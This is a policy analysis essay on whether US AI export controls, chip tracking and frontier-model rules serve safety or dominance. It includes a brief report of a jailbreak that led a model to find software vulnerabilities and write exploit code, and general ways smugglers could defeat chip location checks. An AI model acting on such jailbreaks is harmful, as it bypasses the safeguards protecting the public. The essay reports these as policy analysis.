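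### US policy towards its own developers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, so the federal government had some power over domestic developers without a new law from Congress. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. A government seeking safety might have thought the order was badly designed, but it would probably have replaced the reporting requirements.

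In December 2025 Trump signed a further order, on federal pre-emption of state AI laws (Lathrop GPM, 2026). The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by saying that American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI law (Pillsbury, 2026). That law deals with algorithmic discrimination, and companies have ordinary reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, so the campaign against state laws is weaker evidence than the repeal that the aim is dominance.

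The administration changed direction in 2026. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first in order to beat China. Then, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

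1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

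Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models, so testing is formally voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes three gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift from AI safety under Biden to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

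An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days for testing. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The loudest public objection was that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version with the shorter review. Giving up testing time after complaints about the race points to dominance or to safety through a lead, but only modestly, because the longer review would also have been voluntary.

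In practice the policy may be stricter than its text. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that a company that refuses to take part now has to worry that the government will impose export controls on its model at the last minute. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. If companies can't safely refuse such requests, federal policy is closer to a binding standard than to voluntary testing, though nobody outside the process knows what the standard is.

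These informal restrictions do reduce American companies' sales. But they apply only to a model's release, so the developer can still train it and use it internally. They also give the government and selected partners early access. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A state seeking dominance could readily accept restrictions that let its own agencies use a powerful model first. Limits on training, or on a company's use of its own models to build better ones, would set such a state back much more.

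The White House has since asked for more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a body called the SI Force set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The deadline's value as evidence depends on whether developers face any consequence for ignoring it or failing the audit.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Three states do impose duties on frontier developers. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's is due to apply from 2027, and Illinois legislators passed theirs in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which puts them at the reporting level. American developers therefore face some AI safety law, but these laws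 are weak evidence about the purpose of chip controls because state legislators have no say over exports. The federal government's treatment of the laws is better evidence.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals on frontier AI as they stood on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

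- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original in July, with audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk for the largest developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Representative Lori Trahan leads the revised version.
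- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had announced an outline in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

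The SAFE AI Act would matter most for this test because its limits on the growth of capabilities at home would come close to committing the United States to use its lead to slow down. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though, and Hashim, who likes the bill, considers this its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill and a president enforced it, that would be strong evidence that American policy had a safety purpose. For now it is a draft with one Republican supporter, so it is mainly evidence of what its sponsors want. How hard the White House works for or against the three bills will be more revealing, since any of them would supply the legal power whose absence is now a large part of the government's excuse for not restricting developers.

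Federal policy in 2025 suggested that the government was pursuing dominance, or seeking safety by keeping a lead, because it removed duties on domestic developers that it already had the power to impose. The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Officials have held back releases by American developers at some commercial cost, but the process is secret, mostly limited to cyber risk and easy to abandon.

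### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against an American AI company, resulting in the strictest limit any US developer had faced. The case is hard to classify because the order mentioned only foreigners.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

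Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

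The legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second ground against every foreign person in the world. Commerce also had not previously treated remote use of software as an export, and it had published three advisory opinions to that effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly notes that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's code or numerical parameters.

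This weakens the excuse that export law cannot restrict domestic developers. Officials interpreted the law very broadly when they wanted to stop an American company from offering a product. They still had no obvious way to use it against an American customer or a domestic training run, so the excuse still holds for caps on training but is less convincing for limits on release.

**Safety.** The reading most favourable to the government is that officials feared anybody could use Fable 5 for cyberattacks, and used the fastest power they had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. They had first tried to persuade the company to pause. Sacks says that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the jailbreak made a cyber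 weapon usable. On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The jailbreak seems to have added little, which weakens this reading. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. If the weaker models were just as useful to an attacker,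 removing Fable 5 made nobody much safer. Still, officials may have been honestly mistaken, and a government that had just learned of a possible cyber weapon might prefer to act before running tests.

The directive's wording fits a dominance motive, an attempt to keep a powerful capability in American hands. American criminals can misuse a hacking tool as well as foreign criminals can, yet the directive left Americans free to use it. Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence. When he lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported.

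But the directive was a strange way to pursue dominance. It locked out allies along with rivals, barred some of the engineers Anthropic needed to improve its models, and gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a competing model the next day and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have started building the model before the directive, but it could have chosen the marketing in response. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, also argues against reading the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or other allies. A state that understood dominance as market share would have avoided all this, while one that cared more about denying capabilities to rivals might have accepted these drawbacks for a few weeks.

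**The quarrel with Anthropic.** Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. When the directive arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw the company out. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models.

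The restriction on GPT-5.6 counts against this explanation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released it to a list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI had no public feud with the administration. But the government sent OpenAI a request before a wide release, whereas it threatened Anthropic with prosecution after one. Anthropic's feud could explain this difference in treatment, even if it doesn't explain why the government intervened at all.

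Suppose an analyst gives safety, dominance and the quarrel a probability of one third each. The analyst thinks officials would leave comparable models alone with probability 0.3 if they wanted safety or dominance, and 0.9 if they wanted to punish Anthropic. The chance that they would then restrict OpenAI's next model is 0.6 under safety or dominance and 0.2 under the quarrel. The probability of both facts is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 under either safety or dominance, and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under the quarrel, so all three explanations are back at one third. Different numbers would favour either the quarrel or the other two explanations, but neither fact does much to separate safety from dominance.

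The government's own test results could provide better evidence on the quarrel. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard. Their letter also asked what criteria would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The quarrel would be a less likely explanation if the results showed that Fable 5 was much more dangerous than its competitors, and a more likely one if they showed no difference.

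The most useful evidence of whether the controls serve safety or dominance may come the next time officials issue such an order. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A company that can check nationality could respond to an identical order by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. If officials accepted that for a model they had called dangerous, they would be protecting an American advantage more than the public. If they demanded that the company withdraw the model at home as well, that would point to safety.

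## Second test: who decides and who enforces?

The second test is who holds authority over a control, and whether anyone outside the state can check or overrule them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026 and lifted the last restrictions eighteen days later. Nobody outside the executive branch had to agree to either step. A government that only wanted to prevent a catastrophe could share this authority, because a competent outside body would refuse the same dangerous uses. But one that wants to stay ahead needs to keep its discretion, because it can't know in advance which chips or buyers will matter to its lead, and an impartial body might apply the same limits to the country's own companies.

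### Five powers

A state can share some of its authority while keeping the most important part. For example, it might let foreign inspectors count chips but keep the right to change the limit overnight. It therefore helps to divide authority into five powers and ask who holds each one.

| Power | Who holds it under US chip rules | What sharing it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | BIS | A technical panel with foreign members proposes the limit |
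| Granting exceptions | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy Departments | Published criteria and an independent appeal |
| Inspecting | BIS, if the host government consents | Inspectors from several countries, who also visit American data centres |
| Punishing | BIS and the Justice Department | A joint body confirms a breach before anyone imposes a penalty |
| Changing the rule later | BIS | Changes need notice and other parties' agreement |

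The power to change the rule matters most, because whoever holds it can take back a concession on any of the other powers. For example, the US government halted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and let them resume in July, although the chip had not changed. Exceptions are also valuable to a state seeking dominance, because officials can trade them for favours.

Inspection is the one power Washington can't exercise alone. American officers need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a buyer in China, and in October 2022 BIS announced that it would put companies on its restricted lists if their government kept preventing such visits. The need for consent doesn't show whether the controls serve safety or dominance, because any state would need it to inspect data centres in another country.

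Congress may soon share power over exceptions. According to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced chips. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. The Act would be a real check on officials, but it would do nothing for other countries. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, complains that the government has let too many chips reach China, so she would presumably use the new power to block more sales.

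### American authority over foreign-made chips

In outline, the foreign direct product rule requires an American licence for a chip from a foreign factory if the chip meets three conditions:

1. The factory made it with certain American technology or software, or with major equipment that came from such technology.
2. The chip is fast enough to fall into a controlled category.
3. It is going to a covered country, or to a company with its headquarters in one.

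The rule dates from 1959, but it became a major instrument only in 2020, when BIS used it to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. BIS wrote a version for advanced computing chips in October 2022.

A state seeking safety would want this reach too. Without it, a Chinese company could order equivalent chips from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, and the control would do little except lose business for American sellers. Whether the governments of those places have any say is more revealing. In December 2024 BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies from a new version of the rule for chipmaking tools, which left them to run their own controls, but Washington decided who qualified. Faisal reports that the MATCH Act, another of the three bills, would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese tools and give partners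 150 days to align their own rules. Allies would then have to adopt the American rule or be subject to it anyway, so they would not share authority over it.

US law also gives a refused buyer few ways to object. The exporter usually applies for the licence, so BIS tells the exporter when it intends to refuse, and the exporter has 20 days to respond. Anyone directly harmed by the final decision can then appeal within 45 days, but the appeal goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but a committee of US departments must vote for it unanimously.

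The courts offer little more recourse. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts licensing from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. When Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued over its place on the Entity List, a federal appeals court considered only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal powers, and in 2022 it refused to suspend the listing. Someone accused of breaking the rules has more protection than someone who wants to buy a chip, because BIS must offer a hearing before it imposes a fine.

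The lack of an independent appeal is only weak evidence that chip controls serve dominance. Refusals often rest on secret intelligence about who a buyer really is, and governments with different aims keep such decisions away from judges. But a government could let a panel with security clearances review refusals without revealing much. Accepting binding review by people it did not appoint would suggest that the controls serve safety, because a state seeking dominance would lose its freedom to refuse chips to a harmless competitor.

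### How a chip can show where it is

The same five powers apply to controls built into a chip. One of these, a location check based on delay, works as follows:

1. The chipmaker stores a secret key in each chip and records a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that chip's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
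3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.

The random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing a reply in advance. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Suppose a chip licensed for a data centre in Malaysia answers a landmark server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, round trip. The chip can't be more than 1,200 km away, and if the signal travelled by fibre, it is within 800 km. Sanya, on China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China.

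A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. The more serious attack is to extract the secret key and put it in a device next to the landmark, so the chip must resist tampering. The method is also too coarse for a landmark in Hanoi to distinguish a chip in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border, and a slow reply may only mean a bad connection. And a Chinese company can still rent a chip that stays in Malaysia and use it remotely.

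Nvidia already has a tool of roughly this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which uses communications delays and other server data to assess where a chip is, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In a press release of 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The requirement did not extend to American neoclouds, which makes sense for catching smugglers but would be a large gap for verifying an international agreement.

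### Locks and who holds the keys

A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong place, while a lock gives somebody power over whether the chip works at all. In one common design, the chip contains an authority's public key and runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence, a short message that the authority has signed with its private key. The licence might cover a month or a certain number of operations. When it runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner obtains another, which the authority can refuse to sign.

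The chipmaker would be the most convenient holder of the private key, since it already signs the chip's firmware. But it has to obey its home government, so a foreign buyer is not much safer if Nvidia holds the key than if the Commerce Department does. A government that holds the key alone can cut off any buyer, including a harmless competitor, so a state seeking dominance would give up nothing under either arrangement.

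A chip can also require signatures from several parties, in which case control depends largely on the voting rule. Suppose the United States, China and three other countries each hold a key. If every renewal needs all five signatures, any one country can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If three signatures are enough, neither the United States nor China can stop or renew anything alone. But if the other three countries are close American allies, they and the United States can outvote China every time, so control is less shared than it appears.

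The default matters too. If chips keep running unless all five countries sign a shutdown order, any one country can block a shutdown of its own laboratories, even reckless ones. A state worried about catastrophe would probably prefer majority rule, even though a majority could then shut down that state's laboratories too.

A treaty body could hold the key for all its members, with its own staff and published procedures. This would give it more direct power than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but can't switch them off. The leading state would give up the most if the lock covered chips in its own data centres, so agreeing to that would be very strong evidence of a safety purpose. If the lock covered only exports, the leading state would give up its discretion over foreign buyers, but its own laboratories would remain unrestricted.

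None of these arrangements means much if one party can rewrite the firmware that enforces them. Whoever signs firmware updates may be able to send one that ignores the other countries' keys, and so change the rule later. Academic proposals such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would have chips enforce rules agreed on by several states, also depend on who controls those updates. Other states would need to inspect the design, and preferably some of the finished chips.

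### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed mainly at catching smuggling, would put some of these ideas into American law. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025 with three other members of each party (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill has changed a good deal since then.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that go abroad. Commerce could accept periodic audits, statements from an American company that it still controls the chips, timed location checks through a landmark server, or another method it considers reliable, so the mechanism would not have to be in the chip.

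The amendment leaves nearly all five powers with the Secretary of Commerce:

- The Secretary chooses the mechanisms and may vary them by region and by company, in light of American foreign policy objectives among other things.
- The Secretary may verify where each exported chip is and keep a register of locations and users.
- The Secretary may require stronger mechanisms after a later assessment.
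- The Secretary may waive the requirements on certain grounds, including the burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

The Secretary would have to consult three other departments and the public, but no foreign government or international body would have a formal role. The amendment also carries over the 2018 Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies would have as little recourse to the courts as they now have over licences.

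Two clauses say that the amendment does not require Commerce to demand a kill switch or a "geofencing" feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The clauses don't forbid Commerce from doing these things, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. Still, the bill has become milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, includes passages on ways to verify what work a chip is doing and to alter the functions of smuggled chips, neither of which the 2026 amendment mentions.

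The same 2025 draft sets out the bill's purpose in a list of findings. The first is that American technology "should serve as the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". Another is that protecting exported chips from diversion would bolster American competitiveness and national security. The findings do not mention accidents, loss of control over AI, or misuse by American developers. The draft would also have let Commerce issue a foreign direct product rule to ensure the "global competitiveness" of American chips. The 2026 amendment calls for mechanisms that ensure American "technology leadership".

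This evidence is unusually direct. The findings and the Secretary's broad discretion point to dominance or to safety through a lead. The tracking itself is uninformative, because any export control needs some way to catch smugglers. One finding slightly complicates this reading, because its drafters hoped that better tracking would allow more flexible export rules and larger shipments to more countries. That fits dominance through market share, though a safety researcher might also welcome chips that are easier to trace.

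The bill's supporters mostly talk about China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Brian Mast: "This is about winning the AI Arms Race". FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to back the bill as national security legislation. Warren, whose worries are broader, also called for limits on "unlimited development" of AI at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come".

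The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, though its later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes Foster's account easier to believe. When lawmakers moved in July to add the three bills to the defence bill, Beijing objected, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

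Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls its audits "periodic", and a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can move the chips first. The added enforcement would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

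The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes Scott's endorsement of the chip measures on 3 December as significant. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the final defence bill, but they had not released it by 4 December. The Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law.

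### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the chip and provide supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

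Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, arguing that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and it had other reasons to discourage purchases. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and its officials were soon urging firms to avoid the H20. Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying the charge. Neither side's statement is strong evidence, but the dispute shows why custody matters. Even if the H20 had no back door, a Chinese buyer would have to trust every later firmware update from a company that must follow American law.

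A location check that its makers announce and document is not a back door, but it could look like the beginning of one to a government with no access to the design and no say over updates. The United States could reduce this suspicion by letting independent experts examine the firmware and by giving buyers a way to confirm that their chips run the version the experts examined. Some senators may object on patriotic grounds, but these steps would barely hinder a government that only wanted to verify locations.

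### When no other body can do the job

A defender of American authority has a good reply to most of this. No international body today has the staff, technical knowledge or legal powers to run chip controls. Setting one up could take years of negotiation, and China might use a seat on it to delay decisions or learn what American intelligence knows. A government that sincerely feared a catastrophe might conclude that it had to act alone. COCOM, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, worked partly because it excluded the Soviet bloc.

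This reply is strong, so unilateral control should usually count as uninformative, or at most as weak evidence for dominance or safety through a lead. But urgency explains the first version of a rule better than later versions, and the United States has had more than four years since October 2022 to add outside checks. It can also act quickly and accept review afterwards. For example, an emergency restriction could take effect at once and expire after 90 days unless a multinational panel confirmed it.

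A government could answer the suspicion more fully by offering to hand authority over later. It can easily promise to do so "when a capable body exists" if it also decides what counts as capable. A more credible offer would specify which powers it would transfer and under what conditions, and the transfer would happen by default once someone else confirmed that those conditions were met. The government could also fund the body now, by training inspectors or paying for landmark servers that several countries run together. A state seeking dominance would be reluctant to help build an institution that could later overrule it.

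Someone who believes safety depends on keeping a lead might refuse such an offer because the body could fall under a rival's influence. That is a reasonable worry about giving one rival a veto, but a weaker reason to reject every outside check. Allies could review refusals or help run the register of exported chips without giving China any say. Under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would consider whether better tracking justifies looser export rules for some countries, but nothing in it would let those countries help run the register.

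## Third test: is the trigger tied to catastrophic risk?

Even a chip control that several governments ran together could restrict the wrong developers. Who gets restricted depends on the control's trigger, the condition that brings it into force. A government worried about catastrophe has reason to tie the trigger to dangerous capability, such as the ability to build a model that could help someone design a pathogen. If a government wants to stay ahead, it has reason to use nationality instead, or how close a rival has come to the leader.

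These triggers give different results for a rival that does nothing dangerous. Suppose a Chinese company wants chips to train a cheap translation model. The model would take customers from American companies, but it wouldn't give anyone a weapon. The company would get its chips under a trigger tied to catastrophic risk. Such a trigger would hinder a state seeking dominance, because the state would have to let a commercial competitor grow.

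### Four kinds of trigger

Officials can't measure danger directly, so they measure something that they hope goes along with it.

| Trigger | When officials can check it | How it can miss the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | Before the sale | Many slower chips can do the work of a few fast ones |
| Size of a cluster | When someone builds or rents it | A small cluster can train for longer, or run a model that someone else trained |
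| Training compute | During training, from the developer's records | Better algorithms need fewer operations |
| Measured capability | Once there is a model to test | Tests can overlook an ability or come too late |

Chip speed and cluster size are measured in operations per second, while training compute is a total number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns readers not to confuse the two, because the abbreviations, FLOPS for the rate and FLOP for the total, are nearly the same. A limit on the rate doesn't forbid any particular model, but it can make training a large one take too long to be worthwhile.

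The triggers lower in the table are more closely tied to the danger, but officials can check them only later and with more help from the developer. An export agency has to decide before a chip leaves the country, when the buyer's model may not exist yet. It would probably use chip speed as the trigger whether its goal was safety or national dominance, so that choice doesn't show which goal it has.

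The reasons an agency gives for its chosen speed can reveal more. In January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on chips with a TPP below 21,000, it also required a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority", which is about America's position relative to other countries. It did not argue that chips under these limits were too slow to train a dangerous model.

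### What a limit of 12 million TPP allows

The November 2026 rule on remote access combines a cluster trigger, the line at 12 million TPP, with a nationality trigger, which covers companies with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. To see what such a company could do just below the limit, it helps to have the full formula for TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. The formula excludes any speed a chip gains by skipping zeros.

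An Nvidia H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure in a draft treaty. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 each, which is close to the H100's figure.

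Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives about 760 H100s. The time they would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI regulation, follows in three steps:

1. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
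3. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or 10.6 years.

In three months, the same cluster could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 is roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the ten years to about five without changing the chip's TPP.

A Chinese company therefore can't complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a useful time on one cluster below the limit. It might get around this by renting several clusters because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds data centres together only if they are networked to work as a unified whole.

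Smaller training runs can also matter. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which 760 H100s could perform in five months. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a cluster of only a few.

In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to block computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. The limit roughly suits that aim, but officials could have chosen the aim because they feared what the models would do or because they feared the competition.

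### Why a low limit doesn't prove dominance

The limit of 760 chips is low compared with American data centres that hold many thousands, but that doesn't by itself show that Washington simply wants to keep Chinese companies small. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. This threshold is about one forty-seventh of the American limit and applies to the United States as well as China.

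They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and they would rather set it too low than too high. They also want to stop a developer from spreading one large training run across many small clusters. Neither reason has to do with one country's lead. At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point above which the draft bans training. A cluster at the American limit would need 39 days. The American limit is rather loose by the standards of people whose main aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

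The consequences of crossing a limit matter at least as much as how high the limit is. Under the draft treaty, the owner of a large cluster must accept inspectors but may keep using it for permitted work. Under the American rule, the customer may lose access if officials refuse a licence. A government that set a low limit but monitored those above it instead of refusing them would give up more of its advantage than one that set a high limit and refused everyone above it.

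### The rise and decline of the 10²⁶ threshold

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. The lower threshold is a good example of a trigger tied to risk, because it is stricter where a small model could do unusual harm. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to present systemic risk, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

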